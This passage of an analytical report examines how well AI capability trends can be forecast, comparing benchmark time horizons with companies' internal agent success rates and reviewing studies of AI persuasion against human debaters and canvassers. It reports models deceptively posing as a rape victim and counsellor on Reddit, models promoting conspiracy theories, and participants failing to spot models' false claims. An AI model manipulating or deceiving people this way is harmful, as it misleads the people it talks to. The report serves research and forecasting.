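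The rise since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate. OpenAI found that its agents' work on monitoring grew notably between January and August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. To explain the entire 23-percentage-point gain on two- to four-hour tasks, 43% of all tasks would have had to switch from the second kind to the first, which is unlikely.

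The two October success rates give a rough time horizon. In logits, they are −0.16 and −0.62. The midpoints of the two task-length bands, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which is one doubling, so success falls by 0.46 logits each time task length doubles. Extending that line gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

### A gap of 33 or 41 times

Naam finds similarly short 80% horizons. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and from Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (listed as updated on 13 October). For matched models, the converted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

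Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the matched comparison uses the same figures, the benchmarks implied horizons of between six and seven hours for those companies' models.

An agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes can still be useful for much longer tasks. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes instructing it and checking the result. At a 46% success rate, the average saving is 0.46 × 180 − 20, or 63 minutes. If instructing and checking take 90 minutes, the researcher loses time on average. OpenAI's staff evidently find plenty of tasks worth delegating. The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from just over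 $600 in mid-August, according to The Rundown AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

### Do the replies to Naam close the gap?

One of three replies Naam lists to his own argument is that the capability index may be the wrong way to convert between models and time horizons. Small errors in the index become large errors in hours because the conversion is exponential. With Ho and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.2 units doubles the horizon. But removing a factor of 33 would take an error of 0.95 units (ln(33)/3.69), which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

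The gap also remains without the index. METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, though that comparison is shaky because of the doubts about METR's 80% horizons. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did less well on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite. This is better evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

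Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain why the ratios for the best available model are about four times the matched ones (133 against 33, and 177 against 41), but not the matched ratios themselves, because those compare each company's results with what benchmarks imply for its own models.

Anthropic's agents might still do much better at real work than their index scores suggest, but the company's published figures don't allow a comparable test. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude gave some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of all work, weighted by human working time, and can't be converted into a success rate. METR saw more of Anthropic's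 internal evidence, but outsiders can't see most of the key parts because they are redacted.

The strongest reply is that some internal tasks are impossible for anyone. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in the hardware, or to use data that no longer exist. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, because people have completed most of them. If a share *q* of OpenAI's tasks is impossible, the success rate on the rest is the measured rate divided by 1 − *q*. Applying this to OpenAI's rates for March and October gives very different pictures of progress:

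| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March and October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March and October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes, 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 minutes, 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes, 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 minutes, 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 minutes, 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 minutes, 44 minutes | 6 months |

The 80% horizons are rough, because they extend a line through two bands to tasks much shorter than those in either. Naam claims that the gap is widening, and found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected. The first row of the table shows the same slow growth at 80%, but its 50% horizon doubled every five months, not far from METR's recent pace. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even the 80% horizon would have doubled every six months.

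Impossible tasks can't plausibly explain the whole gap. If agents' true 80% horizon were about six and a half hours, their 35% success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks would mean that 56% of those tasks were impossible.

### Are they counting the same hours?

The two measures also time tasks differently. METR's times come mostly from contractors new to a project, who probably work more slowly than people who know it. OpenAI estimates how long its researchers' tasks would take a person, and the estimate will be shorter if that person already knows the code. If newcomers take three times as long, OpenAI's 12 minutes correspond to 36 of METR's, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to 11. If 20% of the tasks are also impossible, it shrinks to about 4.

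Both adjustments are guesses, but neither is extreme. The two measures also treat unclear instructions differently. METR's tasks state what counts as success, while a researcher may leave out something important and have to correct the agent halfway through. OpenAI would count that correction as an intervention, so the task wouldn't be an unassisted success. The factor of 33 is therefore evidence that a forecast in METR's hours can't be read directly as hours of an employee's work, but it is a poor estimate of how much benchmarks exaggerate ability.

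A forecaster can correct for a constant gap by adding a fixed delay. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay is 18 months for a gap of a factor of 33 and about seven months for a factor of 4. A fixed delay won't correct the forecast if the gap keeps widening.

### Work that only people can mark

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

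Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than practical usefulness. Two verbal ratings also give a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate, and getting from "borderline" to "useful" could take one more year or five.

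METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar pattern in work at AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary.

### Why fast feedback may divide the trends

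Reinforcement learning requires a grade for each attempt. If a program can grade an attempt in one second, a thousand machines can grade a million attempts in about 17 minutes. If it takes six months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, each line of work produces two grades a year. Developers can use ratings from humans or another model instead, but a model trained on those may learn to get high ratings without doing the task well.

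Fast checks also help after training. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can run a test to recognise a correct answer, five attempts give it an 83% chance of success (1 − 0.7⁵). If it can't tell which answer is right, the extra attempts may add little. A trend measured on checkable tasks reflects the benefits of fast checks both during and after training, so it should carry over best to other work that can be checked quickly.

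However, whether work can be checked doesn't fully explain OpenAI's figures. Engineers can usually test inference and serving code for correctness and speed, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of those tasks. Perhaps the tasks were longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems. Fast feedback is probably important but not sufficient for a trend to carry over to real work.

Judgement may also be improving, but more slowly than performance on checkable tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still criticised agents' research judgement in interviews and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. These are recollections about a few ideas, so they can't show how fast research judgement is improving.

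Better measurements will take a lot of researchers' time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which METR could in theory complete in a day if nothing broke. If each run instead produced an AI-designed evaluation that took a researcher an hour to assess, marking all 1,000 would take 25 working weeks.

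## Can persuasion be put on a trend line?

A program can't score persuasion either, because a persuasive argument is one that changes what somebody thinks or does, so testers have to try arguments on people, often thousands. They have measured the results in three main ways, each with its own definition of human-level persuasion, and none has yet produced a long series of comparable scores.

### Points, percentiles and pennies

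Most large studies measure attitude shift. Participants rate their agreement with a claim, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100, then talk to an AI model and rate the claim again. Researchers compare their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, which removes any change that comes just from answering the question twice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Human level on this measure is the shift that a particular group of people achieves on the same task. In that study it ranged from 4.7 points for random members of the public to 9.7 for elite debaters after coaching, so two models could both be called "as persuasive as a human" even if one shifted attitudes twice as much as the other.

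*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead had models write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and had contractors rate them. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Human level on this scale is the 50th percentile, but the humans are people who choose to argue on that forum. The scale also measures what raters thought of an argument, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

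Researchers in Zurich covertly ran a live version of the test by having GPT-4o post on the forum itself. According to Linch, its accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. If persuasive skill follows a normal distribution, the gap between the two results is 1.3 standard deviations. A chart that included both would show a large advance, even though both came from the same model.

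The third measure is behaviour. In one of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The score is the average percentage donated minus the control group's average, so one point is a penny per person. Human level is what professional fundraisers raise from the same pool of participants.

Points of agreement, percentiles and pennies can't be converted into one another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations with a lot of information, which shift attitudes well, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A developer could therefore improve a model on one scale and make it worse on another.

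Even two measurements of attitude shift may not be comparable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average shift of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed with the claim. A study that recruits more opponents will therefore measure a larger shift from the same model. The result also depends on when participants give their second rating, since only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

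### How many people does it take to see a one-point gain?

Suppose that 500 people talk to a model and another 500 form the control group. The final ratings average 59 in the first group and 50 in the second, so the attitude shift is 9 points. Assume that final ratings still have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for each person's starting rating. The standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* people is then 20 × √(2/*n*), or 1.26 points for groups of 500, which gives a 95% interval of 9 ± 2.5 points.

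The assumed 20 points is realistic. For groups of 1,000, the formula gives an interval of ±1.75 points. The 2026 experiments had about 1,000 conversations for each human group and more for the AI models, and the intervals for the gap between humans and AI were about ±1.5 points.

A researcher who wants to compare two models can leave out the control group, because subtracting the same control average from both scores doesn't change the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs this many people:

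*n* = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

| True gain between two models | People per model | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 500 |
| 3 points | 700 | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 12,500 |

Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour. If a session takes 20 minutes, detecting a one-point gain between one pair of models on one measure costs about £50,000 in participants' pay. This is a major reason there are so few data points per model generation. The 2025 experiments, which had nearly 20,000 participants and only four models, did establish a gap of 1.25 points between two of the models (*p* = .004).

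Trends fitted to small studies are very uncertain. Suppose persuasion really improves by one point a year, and researchers test one new model a year for four years, each with 1,000 people and 1,000 controls. The fitted slope will typically be 1 point a year, with a 95% interval of ±0.8. If a group of human experts is 4 points ahead of the latest model, the forecast time to match them could be anywhere from about two years to more than 18. This range includes only the error from sampling people, and assumes the researchers changed nothing else.

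### Does a bigger model persuade better?

The earliest large study of this question, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 American adults. Some participants read messages by human researchers instead, and a control group read nothing. A model of average size, with 38 billion parameters (adjustable values), shifted attitudes by 5.8 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size added 1.26 points, so a model ten times as large would be about 2.9 points more persuasive (1.26 × ln 10).

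Hackenburg and colleagues call this sharply diminishing returns, because each further gain requires multiplying the model's size again. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. But under a logarithmic law, persuasiveness would rise in a straight line over time rather than level off if developers multiplied the size of their models by the same factor every year.

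The 2024 paper's case for an "imminent ceiling" relied more on why large models did better. Large models were more reliable than small ones at writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. After the researchers adjusted for this, model size no longer had a significant effect, and the best models already had perfect scores on all three. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they limited their conclusion to static messages from models that hadn't been trained to persuade.

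In the 2025 experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A forecast that applied the 2024 ceiling to AI persuasion in general would have missed this large gain from changing the format.

### Gains from scale and gains from method

For *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. They randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight prompts, which instructed the model, for example, to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. To isolate the effect of scale, they gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation. Among these models, ten times the training compute added 1.83 points. Across all the models, it added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13.

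They then tested changes in method, including post-training, which follows a model's training on its main body of text. They also trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. The last column of the table shows how long growth in compute would take to produce each gain if compute grew fivefold a year, the middle of the range that Sarma and colleagues give for frontier models.

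| Change | Gain in attitude shift | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 points | 1.4 years |
| New post-training by OpenAI (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.50 points | 3.1 years |
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 points | 2.6 years |
| Reward model, on open models | 2.32 points | 2.1 years |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 points | 2.1 years |
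| Reward model, on models already post-trained by companies | 0.63 points | 7 months |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 points | 5 months |

These gains can't simply be added together. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than the average condition they tested. Personal information had a small effect, although many people had expected personalised arguments to be the main danger.

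Compute was a poor guide to which company's model would persuade best. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so by the overall slope it should have scored 1.2 points higher, but it scored 1.25 points lower than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Grok 3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o and should have scored 1.7 points higher than that version, but it scored 2.7 points lower. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the slope was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so it could have been zero.

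### A trend made of steps

If method matters more than scale, persuasion scores will tend to rise in steps, whenever a developer changes its post-training or someone finds a better prompt. The slope of a trend line then depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. The two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points, a rate of 5.5 points a year. Based on the same set of experiments, growth in compute alone would add 1.1 points a year. A ten-point gain would take less than two years at the first rate and nine years at the second.

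Measured persuasion can also fall because a model refuses the task. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most of the models substantially increased belief in the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. On a chart of how well models promote conspiracies, GPT-5.2 would appear as a large drop, even though it may have been able to do the task.

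New methods also make old models more persuasive. The reward model raised the attitude shift of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, slightly above the 8.6 points of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. A forecaster must either hold the method fixed, which understates what a determined user could do, or use the best method known at each date, which mixes progress in models with progress in using them. Pimpale and colleagues handled the same problem by making separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

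Forecasters might avoid the cost of human participants by extrapolating a measure that predicts persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, the best candidate was the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. This number explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of attitude shift. A program could count the claims almost as well as professional fact-checkers.

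But this leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and it may especially miss gains from new methods. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. A trend in the number of claims would have missed most of the improvement, which may have come from better claims or better wording. A developer could also inflate the count by telling a model to list facts, whether or not they persuade anyone.

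### Why the published studies don't add up to a series

A researcher trying to build a trend from the existing literature could start with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combines seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and gave 12 results. To put these on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues divided each difference between AI and humans by the standard deviation of people's responses. The average difference was 0.02 in favour of AI, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point on a 100-point scale.

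The results behind the average varied a lot, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The studies covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some used single messages while others used conversations. They also measured different outcomes. One counted how often quiz players followed the persuader's advice, several measured support for policies, and one asked people how effective they thought a message was. Dividing by the standard deviation puts these outcomes in the same unit but doesn't make them measures of the same thing.

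When Hölbling and colleagues tested model, format and topic one at a time, none had a significant effect. Together, the three explained 82% of the variation between studies. Single messages did worse than conversations, and AI did worse on politics than on health. However, they estimated six numbers from 12 results in the combined analysis, and they warn that it may fit noise. The combined analysis also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 under the same conditions, which is hard to believe.

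Adding the studies in order of date gives something like a trend. AI was slightly less persuasive than humans in the earliest studies, and the average then rose to about equal as later ones were added. But the newer studies also used more conversation and personalisation, so Hölbling and colleagues caution that the change may come from study design rather than better models.

In their list of studies, all five results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from single messages, and all three for Claude come from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. No statistical adjustment can reliably separate the effects of model, format and topic in data like these.

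Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a "clear trajectory" from AI matching ordinary people a couple of years ago to beating the best human persuaders today. That order of events is probably right. But the opponents changed from crowd workers to champion debaters, and the models, prompts and formats changed too, so these studies don't give a rate of progress that a forecaster could extend.

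### What repeated measurement exists

The closest thing to a series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, with dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. *Levers* alone accounts for 76,977 of those participants, all of whom took part within about five months. The large number of participants therefore helps more with measuring one generation of models precisely than with tracking change from one generation to the next.

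AISI supported both *Levers* and the 2026 contest with human experts. Both used British adults, a 0–100 agreement scale and text conversations of two to ten turns. Models prompted to use facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points on average in the 2025 *Levers* experiments, and by 13.9 points in the first two studies of the 2026 contest, which used the same strategy.

The increase of 3.3 points may not all be progress. The 2025 experiments covered hundreds of issues, while the 2026 experiments covered ten policy positions that debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. The 2026 conversations were probably longer (a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of 9 in 2025), and the control groups were different. Both years' experiments used GPT-4o, so it could in principle link the two sets of scores, as shared models can link two versions of a benchmark. But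 this would work only with exactly the same version of GPT-4o, because two versions differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the increase itself.

### Ethics, simulated listeners and audiences that learn

Researchers can't ethically run many of the most informative tests of harmful persuasion. In the Reddit experiment, accounts run by GPT-4o posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, to people who had not agreed to take part. Linch calls the study unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow ethical rules either. Scores from approved experiments may therefore understate what models can do, and the size of the gap could change from one model generation to the next.

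Concern about misuse also limits what researchers share. AISI doesn't allow the release of most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, because they often contain personal data and because someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train more persuasive models. Outsiders can reanalyse the published measurements, but they can't score most of the conversations by a new method.

Simulated listeners would avoid the ethical problems and most of the cost. A tester could have one model try to persuade another thousands of times in an afternoon. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI's Anna Gausen argues that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's output but can't show how well they work. That depends on the listener, what they already thought and the context. AISI therefore treats randomised trials with real people as the gold standard.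 Simulated listeners would also be a poor basis for a long trend, because replacing the listening model with a newer one would change the scale.

Real audiences may also change, whereas benchmark questions stay equally hard as models improve. People might learn to discount arguments they recognise as coming from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but note that the evidence for it is weak so far, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. People could also come to trust AI more as they use it.

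Researchers could separate changes in the audience from changes in the models by retesting an old model, ideally one with open weights, alongside each new model. For example, a model might score 10 points in 2027 and its successor 9 in 2029, which looks like a decline. If the old model scores only 7 when retested in 2029, the new one is 2 points better and the audience has become harder to persuade.

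Testing six models a year, old and new, with enough people to detect one-point differences would take about 38,000 participants, half as many as *Levers* used. Paying them £4 each would cost about £150,000. The issues would be harder to keep constant than the models, because a government may adopt or drop a policy, and people who have heard both sides of an argument for two years may be harder to persuade than people hearing it for the first time.

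## When did models pass human experts at persuasion, and could it have been forecast?

By about November 2025, AI models were better than elite human debaters at changing people's attitudes in typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two around then and published the result in June 2026. The winning models had been on sale since August 2025 or earlier, and a model from 2024 might have done as well. Against other kinds of opponent or by other measures, models may have passed humans as early as 2023, or may not have passed them yet.

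### Debaters, canvassers and crowd workers

The 2026 contest had four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose their main analysis after seeing the results. Three experiments measured how much people's attitudes shifted on ten British policy proposals. Participants chatted with a randomly assigned partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI model.

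The weakest opponents were 132 randomly recruited crowd workers paid £12 an hour. To find stronger ones, the researchers ran a tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and invited roughly the best tenth to the main contest. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted to choose the ten proposals, each did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 opponents were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

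| Human group | Attitude shift | AI's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The last row compares the debaters only with the models in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average over three experiments. The models led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching when measured the same way as in the last row.

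Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which chance could explain (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

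The researchers also estimated 318 individual human scores, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models in those experiments. The researchers adjusted each score towards the group's average, which was necessary because a debater had only about 20 conversations. With a standard deviation of 20 points per conversation, the raw average of 20 conversations has a standard error of 4.5 points. An analysis without this adjustment found three people who seemed to beat the AI, but chance alone could produce more than three.

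The rules may have held the humans back somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers would be faster.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p, a lead of 14.7p (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The June version of the paper gave a lead of 10.8p, which is the figure in Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, and in other early coverage. This experiment was less even than the others because the researchers compared their best-performing model, with a prompt based on earlier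 research into donations, with the average canvasser.

Most of the effect on attitudes was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). At the follow-up, participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 to share, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

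### A tie at human speed

Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI models wrote 294 words and answered almost at once. In the coaching experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested models that they held to the debaters' pace, with a delay of about 92 seconds and a target of 51 words. Models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

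target = (*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average length, *p* is the share of the planned conversations completed, and *M* is the models' average length so far. If the models had averaged 61 words halfway through, their target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5, or 41 words, which would bring their overall average to 51.

Under these limits, the models lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' lead therefore depended on how much they could write in the time available. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Long, instant replies might work partly by giving people less time to think of objections.

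Hackenburg and colleagues think the main cause is the number of factual claims. The limits cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well the partner understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained 75%, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

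But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, so they must have ended up with between four and five. Yet they were as persuasive as slowed-down models that made 12. The debaters' individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose ones that suited the listener.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) suggested that models win because their language expresses more conviction. The 2026 contest doesn't support this. Its models used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though they also hedged less, and adjusting for both didn't reduce their lead.

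The tie matters for forecasting because ChatGPT could already write faster than any debater in 2022. Once models' arguments were nearly as good as an expert's of the same length, that speed was enough to put them ahead. Someone tracking the quality of single arguments of equal length would have expected models to pass experts later than they did.

### Had a 2024 model already crossed?

The contest used GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, but not all of these models faced the debaters. Most of the debaters' conversations took place around November 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and before OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March. The debaters' opponents were almost certainly Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

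Clark reports that the two Claude models were the strongest. The others probably beat the debaters as well. The debaters' AI opponents averaged 13.9 points, so if one of the three had scored only 8.3, as the debaters did, the other two would have had to average 16.7. That is more than the 15.9 points that the 2025 *Levers* experiments predicted for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training.

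A 2024 model may well have been as persuasive as a champion debater before anyone tested this in the 2026 contest. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after its May 2024 release, so the name alone doesn't show how old a given version is. In the *Levers* experiments, the August 2024 version shifted attitudes by 8.6 points. Models with the same fact-based prompt scored 3.3 points higher in the contest than in those experiments. If easier conditions caused the whole increase, the August 2024 version would have scored about 11.9 in the contest, well above the coached debaters. If better models caused all of it, that version would have scored 8.6, level with the debaters before coaching.

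The newer models showed no further progress. The AI average was 13.9 points in the experiments with debaters and about 12.9 once the researchers included the experiment with canvassers, which used models released in 2026. The difference is small, and the researchers found no meaningful variation between experiments, so a line fitted to these results would have a slope of about zero.

### From forum users to world champions

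Earlier studies tested older models against weaker opponents. These studies are best ordered by when their models were released, because publication can take years. For example, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) was published in May 2026 but tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in July 2024.

| Model and release | Human opponents | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
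| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Users of r/ChangeMyView | Rated written arguments | 38th percentile |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Ordinary people | Short debate, with personal data about the listener | GPT-4 ahead in 64.4% of untied pairs |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | People writing arguments | Written arguments | No significant difference |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 20 experienced debaters | Six-turn debate, judged by raters | Llama won 51.2% |
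| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Ordinary people paid by results | Chat during a quiz | 67.5% compliance, against 59.9% for humans |
| Opus 4.1 and two others, by August 2025 | Elite debaters | Attitude shift | AI ahead by 4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Professional canvassers | Donations | AI ahead by 14.7p |

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the GPT-4 result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement. That is about the same as winning 64.4% of the untied pairs, since 64.4/35.6 is 1.81. GPT-4 had an extra advantage in that condition because it was given personal data about its opponents.

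Belluzzo and colleagues held 100 debates and had five people rate each one. The model came sixth out of 21 debaters. With only 100 debates, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%, so either side could be clearly better. Raters scored the model higher on clarity and confidence but about the same on how convincing it was. They judged the debates as onlookers, whereas the debaters in the 2026 contest were trying to persuade the participants themselves.

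Liu and colleagues gave human persuaders a stronger reason to try than many earlier studies had. They split 1,242 participants into persuaders and quiz takers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker picked the answer they were pushing, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers picked the pushed answer more often when Claude was the persuader, both when that answer was right (88.6% against 85.1% for humans) and when it was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%). In percentage points, Claude's lead was about three times as large for wrong answers, but most people accept the right answer anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. The leads are closer in logits, at 0.31 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Claude's influence also declined during the quiz as people found that its advice was unreliable, while the humans' influence didn't,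 so which of them is more persuasive could depend on how long the test lasts.

When models reached "human level" therefore depends on which humans and which test. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's scores for GPT-3.5 and its 2024 models passes the typical forum user between April and June 2023. Models had passed elite debaters by 2025 at the latest, but only matched them when both had to write at the same speed. None of these experiments tested spoken or face-to-face persuasion, so they give no date for it. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

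### Forecasts that nobody could score

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion well before" superhuman general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman predicted the order of the two events but gave no date. The order looks right so far, since models were beating champion debaters when METR put the best model's time horizon on software tasks at about five hours. But he defined neither event. Beating 56 debaters in typed chat might count as superhuman persuasion, or the term might mean being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, which is far beyond a 13-point shift that mostly fades within a year.

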